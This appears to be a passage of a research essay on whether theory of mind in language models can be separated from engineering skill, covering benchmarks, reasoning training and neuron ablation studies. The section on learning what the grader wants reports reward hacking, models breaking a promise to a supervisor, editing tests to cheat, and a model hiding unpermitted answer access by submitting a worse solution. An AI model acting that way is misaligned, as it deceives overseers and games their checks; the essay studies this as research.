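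Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne is part of modeling a person, but it isn't theory of mind. Representing their emotions comes closer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that representing emotions probably helps a model predict text, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a direction in its activations for each emotion. These directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, activity along them changed with the dose, even though the rest of the message was the same.

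But the directions don't by themselves keep a lasting record of how any particular person feels. They represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can use information about a person from earlier points when needed. That makes sense for a system trained to predict the next word, because people's feelings matter to that task only where they affect what comes next.

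It may be harder to keep an engineering model from learning about people's traits, such as skill, than about their beliefs. Karvonen's chess network learned to estimate players' strength from lists of moves alone. Engineering text contains many similar clues. If the first half of a program is careless, the second half is more likely to contain a bug, so a network can predict code better by estimating how good the programmer is.

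### What "unavoidable" can mean

A network can evidently learn much about text without tracking beliefs, though it will do worse on the rare words that depend on them. OLMo 2 mastered a good deal of grammar long before it did better than chance on questions about false beliefs, and its smallest version never did better than chance. These results count against the claim that no network can predict human text well without theory of mind, which is one thing people could mean when they call theory of mind an unavoidable result of predicting such text.

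There is much better support for a weaker claim, that the training objective favours theory of mind and a network will tend to acquire some of it if the network is large enough and has enough text of the right kind. A strong engineering model presumably needs a large network and a lot of text, so a developer who wants to prevent this can mainly change the kind of text. Tracking beliefs doesn't help a model predict a table of forces in a truss, because no entry depends on what anybody believes, but it helps a good deal with a forum thread where one engineer slowly realises that another has been reading a different revision of the drawing. Removing text like the forum thread would weaken the incentive to learn theory of mind, though a developer might not be able to remove enough of it and still have a good engineering model.

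The argument is about predicting what people write, including what they write about engineering, so it also doesn't imply that engineering requires theory of mind. A system trained only to design bridges that stand up in a simulator would have no authors to predict.

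## Does training on mathematics and code improve theory of mind as well?

Training on mathematics and code partly improves theory of mind. Language models trained this way usually get better at tracking what characters in a story believe. They improve less at working out what people want, and they often do worse than ordinary models in simulated conversations. Such training can also teach a model to tailor its work to whatever scores it, though it is debatable whether this counts as theory of mind.

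Most of the evidence comes from comparing similar models with and without training on mathematics and code. It would be easier to compare many models and check whether the ones better at engineering are also better at theory of mind, but they almost certainly would be, even if the two abilities had nothing to do with each other.

### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Suppose six models take an engineering test and a theory-of-mind test. The scores here are invented.

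| Model | Size | Engineering | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 30 |
| B | Small | 30 | 20 |
| C | Medium | 50 | 60 |
| D | Medium | 60 | 50 |
| E | Large | 80 | 90 |
| F | Large | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. But if you compare models of the same size, the better engineer is always worse at theory of mind. The whole correlation comes from the fact that larger models do better on both tests. To remove the influence of size, statisticians calculate a partial correlation from the three ordinary correlations between engineering (E), theory of mind (T) and size (S):

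*r*(E, T without S) = (*r*ET − *r*ES × *r*TS) / √((1 − *r*ES²)(1 − *r*TS²))

If small, medium and large count as 1, 2 and 3, each test has a correlation of about 0.98 with size. The formula then gives (0.92 − 0.96) / 0.04 = −1, a perfect negative correlation.

Real scores have the same problem. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor was responsible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one such factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. The share seems to be higher for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Quantifying construct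 validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, in which the most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. So a high correlation between coding scores and false-belief scores would be very weak evidence of any particular connection between them.

Hou and colleagues came closest to the right analysis because they allowed for the general factor first. They predicted how an unfamiliar family of models would score on each task from the main dimension of the other twelve, then checked whether adding the remaining tasks in the same category improved the prediction. For the false-belief task, this meant adding a task about what characters believe about each other's beliefs. Their psychological categories predicted scores no better than random groupings, but that result is for all the categories together,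 so the two social tasks might still have something in common. The same method would work for engineering and theory of mind, but nobody seems to have used it for that.

Some evidence suggests that social skill varies separately from what standard benchmarks measure. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) found that logical reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and interactive games such as Taboo, while social and emotional skills correlated more with the games. They tested only nine models, so one unusual model could change these correlations a great deal.

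Controlling for model size can also remove too much. Debugging and belief tracking may share some bookkeeping that larger models do better. If so, the partial correlation could be zero even though the two skills overlap, because controlling for size would remove the shared part too. Training a model on technical problems and measuring the change in its theory of mind is more informative.

### Before and after training on checkable answers

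Developers now routinely train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation to solve or a function that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to right answers. The problems are rarely about what anybody believes, so any improvement in theory of mind is a side effect.

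In *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave many models three tests of belief tracking. The table pairs some of the ordinary models with reasoning models and gives the percentage of correct answers for each, with the ordinary model first. In the last two rows, the reasoning model was trained on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Pair | ToMi | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM |
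|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 76 → 93 | 70 → 77 | 60 → 78 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 64 → 81 | 56 → 88 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74 → 79 | 60 → 69 | 55 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60 → 55 | 46 → 43 | 45 → 61 |

The reasoning model did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but Du and colleagues present their work as evidence of a weakness. When a story had several characters and events at different times, R1 often mixed up the facts with what a character believed, and its reasoning often used words such as "tricky" and "confused". These words were more common in 100 wrong answers than in 100 right ones, and the wrong answers were longer. That doesn't show that reasoning caused the errors, because a hard question would produce both more hesitation and more mistakes.

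Du and colleagues also tried to remedy the confusion by interrupting the model whenever one of these words appeared and inserting a summary of where everything was and what each character knew. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on Hi-ToM from 69 to 77 per cent, but barely changed the score of Qwen3-32B, which was already at 88. The confusion therefore looks like a weakness of some reasoning models rather than an inevitable result of technical training.

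None of the pairs isolates the effect of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also trained R1 on writing and other general tasks. Switching off thinking may handicap a model that has learned to rely on it. Qwen3-32B with thinking off did worse than the older Qwen2.5-32B on two of the three tests. The bottom row comes closest to testing a mathematical specialist, because DeepSeek built that model from a version of Qwen2.5 trained heavily on mathematics. It is also the only row where any scores fell, but one small model is weak evidence.

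### Better reasoning or better theory of mind?

De Haan and colleagues compared Claude with its thinking on and off. Even without thinking, it got full marks on stories like Sally's. On longer stories with several layers of belief, it scored 100 per cent with thinking and 92 per cent without. The difference was larger on the new stories modelled on Ullman's, where it scored 71 per cent with thinking and 50 per cent without.

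In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in. Claude evidently could work out what Jake believed but hadn't done so reliably.

This fits de Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them a new way of understanding minds. They rely partly on Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that training on checkable answers mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already have found with enough attempts. Turning off Claude's thinking can't show whether the same is true of theory of mind, because the model has still had all its training. De Haan and colleagues suggest comparing R1 with its base model, allowing both many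 attempts at each question.

Sometimes the improvement is only a change in which mistakes the model makes. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Kim and colleagues (2025), who tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort on reworded ToMi stories.

| Effort | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
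| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect when the character was mistaken but much worse when the character was right, so its average didn't improve. Testing it only on false beliefs would have shown a gain of 37 points. The larger model o1 improved with more effort when the character was right, from 37 to 49 per cent, and stayed above 95 per cent when the character was mistaken, so o3-mini's trade-off isn't a general effect of reasoning.

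In another test, Kim and colleagues asked models separately about a person's beliefs and goals. When o3-mini's effort setting was raised from low to high, its score rose from 72 to 97 per cent on beliefs but only from 38 to 45 per cent on goals. R1 scored 74 per cent on beliefs, about the same as the ordinary model GPT-4o, but 25 per cent on goals, where GPT-4o scored 40. o1 was again the exception, scoring about 60 per cent on goals. Apart from o1, the gains are concentrated in the part of theory of mind that most resembles engineering, which is working out who has which information and whether it is out of date.

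### Conversations without an answer key

All of these tests have right answers, as do the problems the models trained on, but real social situations often don't. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that children's scores on theory-of-mind tests are associated with other milestones in their social development, which is a reason to take the tests seriously. Language models have no comparable milestones, so good scores may not carry over to dealing with people.

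SOTOPIA is closer to a real encounter. Two models play characters with private goals, talk to each other, and are scored from 0 to 10 on how well they achieve those goals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on its hardest scenarios. When each model played against itself, R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 (5.86 vs. 6.34), and o1 scored lower than GPT-4o (5.69 vs. 6.97). The reasoning models also scored lower when every model had GPT-4o as its partner. In the transcripts, they often lost sight of their goals, made poor use of what the other character had said, and reasoned in circles.

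GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have raised its score. Negotiating successfully takes tact and a willingness to compromise as well as understanding the other side, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak theory of mind.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since a model can evidently learn to reason usefully about a conversation if its training rewards doing well in one. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on social scenarios, rewarding it for progress towards its goals. On the hardest scenarios, a version that always simulated several strategies before speaking scored 7.62, while one that replied immediately scored 7.08.

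Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning*, argue that step-by-step deduction suits problems with one verifiable answer but not social situations, where the cues are ambiguous. They used situations from Reddit posts and scored each model's response by its rank among others, from 0 for last to 1 for first. After reinforcement learning with the same reward for good responses, a small Llama model scored 0.50 if it answered directly and 0.52 if it had first learned to reason like R1. For a small Qwen model, reasoning like R1 lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.53. Reasoning in steps designed for social situations, such as considering people's motives, raised the scores to 0.58 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen.

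R1 scored highest among the models Zhou and colleagues hadn't trained, which seems to contradict their argument. But R1 also wrote the questions and judged the responses, so its score may be too generous. The comparison between different ways of training the same small model is more convincing, though it concerns R1's style of reasoning, not the effect of learning mathematics.

Technical training may therefore help a model more with tracking beliefs, such as which drawing a fitter thinks is current, than with interpreting conversation, such as what a client means by "feel safe". The tests of these two skills differ in too many other ways to be sure. But the results are evidence against the idea that a developer could keep improving a language model's engineering while its belief tracking stayed the same.

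### Learning what the grader wants

During technical training, a program called a grader usually scores the model's work, for example by running its code and giving it a point for each test it passes. A model could score well by trying to write code that works or by trying to write whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards only working code, nobody can tell from the results which of these the model was trying to do.

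Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described an AI acting on either preference. Both copies then solved ordinary programming problems, and the researchers calculated

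gap = share of answers with single quotes when the *grader* prefers them − share when the *leadership* prefers them.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the leadership's, and zero if it ignores both. The two preferences have to conflict because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have inferred that everyone likes single quotes and used them to please its users.

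Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from one of OpenAI's training runs for o3, a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was set against the leadership, users or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between the leadership, users and the law changed comparatively little.

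The same thing happened in a test with higher stakes than punctuation. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if they had said that it rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

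Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the average gap on one point of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The evidence that the gap grows over ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models, but the results from the cheating models suggest that the growth isn't limited to o3.

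### Is a model of the grader theory of mind?

A model could please its grader out of habit, without considering what the grader rewards. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. A fixed habit like this can't explain the experiments with quotation marks, where the late checkpoint changed its code to match a supposed preference of the grader that it had only read about. It must have had some general way of using a description of the grader to decide what to write.

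But a model can describe a grader without treating it as having a mind. An engineer who learns that a test rig rejects any weld thinner than six millimetres will make thicker welds without supposing that the rig believes or wants anything. A model can likewise treat "the grader prefers single quotes" as part of the specification. To count as theory of mind, the model's representation would have to include something like beliefs that could be false, or desires that explain what the grader does, and the experiments don't test for either.

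They also measure what a model does with its information, not how well it understands others. The early checkpoint may have known what the grader wanted just as well but been less inclined to provide it. The small changes in the gaps between users and leadership don't prove that the model's understanding of people stayed the same, because equal improvement in responding to both would leave the gaps unchanged.

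Some of the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues describe looks like theory of mind. When they stated a grader's preference in the prompt, one model treated it as a trap and chose the leadership's preference instead, which requires guessing what the people who set the test want to find out. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that had gained access to the right answers without permission. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A program that only counts points would not find a perfect score suspicious, so the model was anticipating what a person would think. However, the transcripts were hand-picked, and these models had all learned from human writing before their technical training began. They may have acquired theory of mind from that writing and put it to use later.

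To find out what training on mathematics and code adds, researchers could ask early and late checkpoints to predict which faults an automatic test will miss and which a human reviewer will miss. If later checkpoints were better only at predicting what the test misses, the model would have learned more about how automatic tests work. If they were also better at predicting what the reviewer misses, training would have strengthened the model's theory of mind, or at least its readiness to use it.

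Which of these is true may not matter much for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about losing independent audits. A system that has learned only its grader's rules can already optimize for a high score instead of a good design. Keeping people out of the training problems wouldn't prevent that, because something still has to score the answers.

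## Do the two abilities use different neurons, and can one be switched off alone?

Large language models use partly different neurons for social questions than for mathematics and code, which is some evidence that the two abilities are located separately. There is very little evidence that one can be switched off alone. Models still answer most social questions correctly when researchers disable the neurons used for them, and nobody has checked whether such a model could still do real engineering.

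### The human comparison

In people, the two abilities depend mostly on different parts of the brain. Thinking about somebody's beliefs activates the medial prefrontal cortex and regions around the temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the head. Many other kinds of hard problem, such as difficult arithmetic, activate frontal and parietal regions known as the multiple demand network. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 adults while they predicted the output of Python programs, and 19 while they did the same for programs in a picture-based children's language. Code activated the multiple demand network strongly, and more than the same problems written as ordinary sentences did. The language network responded much less. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension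 shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found that expert programmers read code with a network that also handles formal logic. Neither study measured activity in the theory-of-mind network, so the evidence for separation comes from comparing different experiments. Predicting a short program's output is also only a small part of engineering.

Some people are far better at technical work than at social tests. In 1999 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues described a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome who did well on questions about how physical objects behave, but poorly at judging states of mind from photographs of people's eyes. These cases are good evidence that somebody can be outstanding at mathematics and bad at a particular social test, but not that anyone has been outstanding at mathematics with no theory of mind at all. In 2019 Morton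 Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind and argued that the claim had failed. Important results hadn't replicated, different tests of theory of mind often gave inconsistent results, and scores depended heavily on language ability. Many autistic people pass false-belief tasks.

### How to find the neurons

Neuroscientists find the theory-of-mind network in a person's brain with a localizer, a pair of matched stimulus sets of which only one needs the ability. The usual pair is false-belief stories and stories about outdated photographs. Researchers can run the same stories through a language model and compare how strongly each unit (one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next) responds to the two sets:

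*t* = (mean on belief stories − mean on photograph stories) / √(*s*²B / *n*B + *s*²P / *n*P)

Here *s*² is the variance of the unit's responses to a set and *n* is the number of stories in it. The researchers then disable the units with the highest *t* and measure which abilities get worse. This step, called ablation, is essential because a unit can respond to the stories without contributing to the ability being tested.

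Attribution patching starts from the model's answer instead. It uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and gives each neuron a score:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the original answer changes as the neuron's activation rises slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, with a gradient of 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that goes from 3.0 to 0 but has a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.03, because the answer hardly depends on it. The score estimates how much the preference for the original answer would fall if you replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt, without running the model again for each of more than a million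 neurons.

Attribution patching misses neurons that have the same activation on both prompts. For example, a neuron that indicates an addition problem will score zero even if the model couldn't add without it. The method finds the neurons that carry the difference between the two answers, which may be only a small part of what the model needs to reach either one.

Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots had used a related idea in 2024 to weaken a technical ability. They scored each neuron by how much more it mattered for one kind of text than for text in general, then deleted the neurons with the highest scores. This selective pruning could make a model much worse at predicting computer code while doing less harm to its predictions of other text. A developer who wants a model that can do engineering but can't model minds would instead have to remove the ability to model minds and keep the ability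 to code.

### Deleting the units that respond to belief stories

If the localizer works on language models, deleting the units that respond to belief stories should damage theory of mind more than deleting other units does. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They looked for belief units by comparing responses to 10 false-belief stories and 10 photograph stories, and for arithmetic units by comparing responses to 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 and 100 sums using numbers from 1 to 20. In each case they set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and tested the model again.

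Deleting the top units did no more harm than deleting units at random. On all three belief-tracking tests, deleting the arithmetic units did more harm than deleting the belief units. At face value, this suggests that models track beliefs with whatever they use for hard arithmetic. But Jamaa and colleagues made this comparison only on the belief tests, so it doesn't show whether deleting the belief units would have harmed mathematical performance.

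I would put more weight on a duller explanation, which is that the localizer picked the wrong units.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers of 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all. The method selects the top 1 per cent, about 1,300 units, even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs. With only ten stories in each set, accidental differences between the sets, such as more mentions of kitchens in one, could easily account for all the units selected.

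Jamaa and colleagues used the units with the lowest *t* as one control group, treating them as the least involved in a task. But a very negative *t* means that a unit responds more to easy sums than to hard ones, so these units may well matter for arithmetic. This could explain why deleting them did more damage on MATH, a set of competition problems, than deleting the top units.

The signal from belief stories seems weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue, and reports how sharply three localizers picked out units in it. Each localizer compares responses to two sets of stimuli, and the measure, *d*′, is the difference between the average responses to the two sets, divided by the spread of the responses. *d*′ was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and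 0.15 for belief stories. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d*′ of 0.15 means that a random belief story gets a stronger response than a random control story only 54 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for language is 84 per cent.

More stories help somewhat. Tsvilodub and colleagues generated 1,400 items. Some were about beliefs, desires, moral intentions, irony and behaviour in economic games, and the rest were controls. They used these items to identify up to 1 per cent of the units in each of 20 models, then deleted those units. The models scored lower afterwards on tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. As a comparison, the researchers also deleted the same number of units that responded about equally to both kinds of item.

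Their statistical estimates are in log odds, which makes it hard to see how small the specific effect was. For a model that starts with 70 per cent accuracy on theory-of-mind tests, the estimates imply a fall to about 64.5 per cent after losing the localized units, and to about 66 per cent after losing the control units. Losing the control units therefore does roughly three quarters as much damage. Only three of the eight versions of the localizer found units whose removal did reliably more harm than removing the controls.

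Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested some of the models on entity tracking, which means following the contents of several boxes as things move between them. Deleting the localized units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind, while the effect on reasoning by analogy was less consistent. Entity tracking doesn't require reasoning about minds, but you would expect this result if models use the same binding mechanism for beliefs, boxes and program variables. The result suggests that deleting theory of mind could also harm debugging, although the study didn't test debugging.

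Ablation can also break something much more basic than theory of mind. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) identifies the parameters that most affect performance on belief stories, excluding those that also matter for predicting ordinary text. The researchers replaced the remaining sensitive parameters, at most 0.005 per cent of those in any part of the network, with an average value. Llama-3-8B's score on stories like Kosinski's fell from 62 to 49 per cent. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

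Most of the models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, so the result doesn't show where theory of mind is located. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way the models represent the positions of words in a text. The pattern of errors also doesn't look like a loss of belief tracking. A model that had lost only that should still do well when a character knows the truth. But in stories about a mislabelled container, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent when somebody had told the character what was inside, and hardly changed when the character was mistaken (50 per cent before, 52.5 after). The drops are probably overestimates, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the most damaging one.

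### A map of 46 tasks

The best evidence for separate neurons comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Han, Andreas and colleagues wrote or adapted 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code and simple algorithms), 9 on everyday physics and 9 on social reasoning. They used attribution patching on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters to identify the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

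The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, those figures correspond to about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random lists of that length, drawn from two million neurons, would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore use largely different neurons, but they share far more than chance would produce.

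Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one task while the model worked on another, by giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table lists the falls by domain.

| Domain | Its neurons disabled: other tasks in the domain | Its neurons disabled: tasks outside the domain | Other domains' neurons disabled: tasks in this domain |
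|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Everyday physics | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

An engineering model should lose as little formal reasoning as possible when its social neurons are switched off. The 2.0-point loss in the bottom row is an average over 37 tasks, 20 of which are formal. Even if all the damage had fallen on those 20, they would have lost an average of only about 3.7 points, which is fairly encouraging for separation by location.

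The evidence for distinct social neurons is weaker. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, which was not significantly more than the 2.0-point drop on tasks in other domains (*p* = 0.074). Disabling neurons from another domain lowered social scores almost half as much. The nine social tasks may have little in common, in which case disabling the neurons for one would have little effect on the others.

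The four groups probably reflect how capable models solve the problems, and not only differences in vocabulary, such as friends and feelings in the social prompts and ropes and water in the physics prompts. When Han and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can't do the reasoning tasks, its neurons showed only a division between language and everything else. Measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning also recovered the four domains much less well than the capable models' neurons did.

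However, the study's "social reasoning" category does not quite match theory of mind. Three of its nine tasks are about emotions, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition. In others, the model has to judge whether an action is moral, or whether someone who gives orders is a boss or a subordinate. Only two concern beliefs or goals. In the goal task, Ali goes to the gym every day, and the model has to say that Ali wants to exercise. In the belief task, Ali sees a candle inside the bakery, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is there. Ali is right about the candle, so a model could answer from the facts alone. None of the study's 46 tasks involves a false belief like Sally's about her marble, so the study provides almost no evidence about where models represent other people's false beliefs.

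### Building the boundary in

Removing an ability should be easier if the developers have given it its own module. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built such models, called MiCRo, in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They took small pretrained models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and made four copies of every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one of these four modules. To make the modules specialize, they trained them on 3,055 worked examples in which GPT-4o had labelled each phrase with the module that should handle it. They trained the router on the same examples, and then the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples.

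The modules kept their specialities through this final stage. Removing the logic module greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social module slightly raised them. Dividing the model did little harm to its performance. On a test of school-level word problems, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 57.2 per cent, compared with 58.0 for an undivided model trained on the same data.

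This is the closest anyone has come to switching off a social component while keeping the mathematics, but it doesn't show that removing the component also removed theory of mind. After removing modules, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning problems, with no dedicated test of belief tracking. There is also good reason to expect much of the model's theory of mind to survive, because each module began as a complete copy of a layer that had already learned about people in pretraining. The logic module may still contain much of what the original model learned about them. Confining an ability to one part of the network from the start of pretraining would avoid this problem. The belief-story localizer also did not reliably identify the social module, though it worked better in the larger model.

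Many large models already have separate components, because a mixture-of-experts design divides each layer into small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly for efficiency and don't decide what each expert is for. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested whether the experts in one such model, Command A+, form modules. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 8 of its 128 main experts for each token.

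For each of six subjects (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they picked the 16 experts that the model used most disproportionately. Before disabling any of them, they wrote down two criteria for counting a group as a module. Disabling the group had to damage its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and the worst damage to a related subject could be at most a third as large as the damage to its own.

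Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Disabling them raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between) from 8 to 49, and affected English much less. The other five groups either failed or gave results that depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage. Disabling the mathematics experts cut accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test, but also by 11 on a test of general reasoning, which is far too much for them to count as a separate mathematics module. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers, the same experts looked like a module, but no longer did after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Disabling the code experts had no measurable effect on the model's ability to solve 60 programming problems, but made the text of such problems much harder for it to predict.

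Some of these tests were very small. The 16-point drop in mathematics was four questions out of 25. Salomone and colleagues didn't test a social family of experts either, so their results offer a warning about method but no evidence about theory of mind. They suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. Theory of mind is presumably more like mathematics, since stories about beliefs use the same words as other stories.

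### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers disable a neuron. Jamaa and colleagues set its activation to zero, which removes the information it carries. Han and colleagues' main method replaces that information with false information. If the prompt says that Ali won, the neuron gets the activation it would have had if Ali had lost, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this method with two gentler ones in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

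| New activation | Social neurons: social tasks | Social neurons: other tasks | Formal neurons: formal tasks | Formal neurons: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the alternative prompt | 5.6 | 1.5 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Average value | 1.9 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The damage remains selective with all three methods, but deleting the social neurons lowers scores on social tasks by only 1.5 points. Jamaa and colleagues ran their belief tests on only 11 models and chose units less precisely, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. The misleading activations are a good way to find out what a neuron does, but they exaggerate the effect of removing it.

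The number of neurons disabled also affects how selective the damage is. When Han and colleagues disabled the top 0.05 per cent for a domain in the same model, accuracy fell by 15 points in that domain and about 1 point outside it, averaged over all four domains. With the top 5 per cent, it fell by 43 points within the domain and 17 outside. A developer who wants to weaken an ability thoroughly therefore has to accept much more damage to other abilities. Jamaa and colleagues deleted 1 per cent, ten times the share in Han and colleagues' main experiment, so some loss of precision is unsurprising.

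The studies also examined different parts of the models. Jamaa and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues deleted parts of the output of whole layers, which carries information for every ability. Han and colleagues examined neurons inside the layers' feed-forward networks, where specialisation may be easier to find, and only at the last token before the answer. Models look up characters' beliefs largely through attention, which moves information between tokens, so Han and colleagues' method would mostly miss a lookup mechanism that served both beliefs and program variables.

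These results are therefore more compatible than they seem. A model could use one set of general mechanisms to track where people and things are, then use different neurons to turn that information into answers about feelings or sums. If so, Tsvilodub and colleagues' deletions would affect the general mechanisms, while Han and colleagues' would mostly affect the specialised neurons. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by using both methods on the same model and questions.

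### How much of each ability would be left?

The models in Han and colleagues' study got about 83 per cent of the social problems right before ablation, which lowered their score by 7.9 points to about 75 per cent. Guessing would get 25. Someone using such a model after ablation might not notice that it understood people less well. Disabling the neurons for all nine social tasks together would presumably impair that understanding more, but would probably also do more harm to other abilities. Even a model that got emotions and social roles wrong might still be able to work out which crack a bridge inspector will miss.

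How much engineering ability would remain is just as uncertain. The code problems in the study ask what a function of a few lines returns, and the arithmetic problems have two or three numbers. None of these experiments tested whether a damaged model could design a truss or find a fault in a large program. Small losses could matter much more in that kind of work, because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step of a 50-step job right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake in about 61 per cent of attempts. If ablation lowers its reliability to 97 per cent per step, that falls to about 22 per cent. Models can catch some of their own errors, so the real loss might be smaller, but a drop of only two points on short questions does not show that engineering ability has survived.

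## Can theory of mind be kept out during training?

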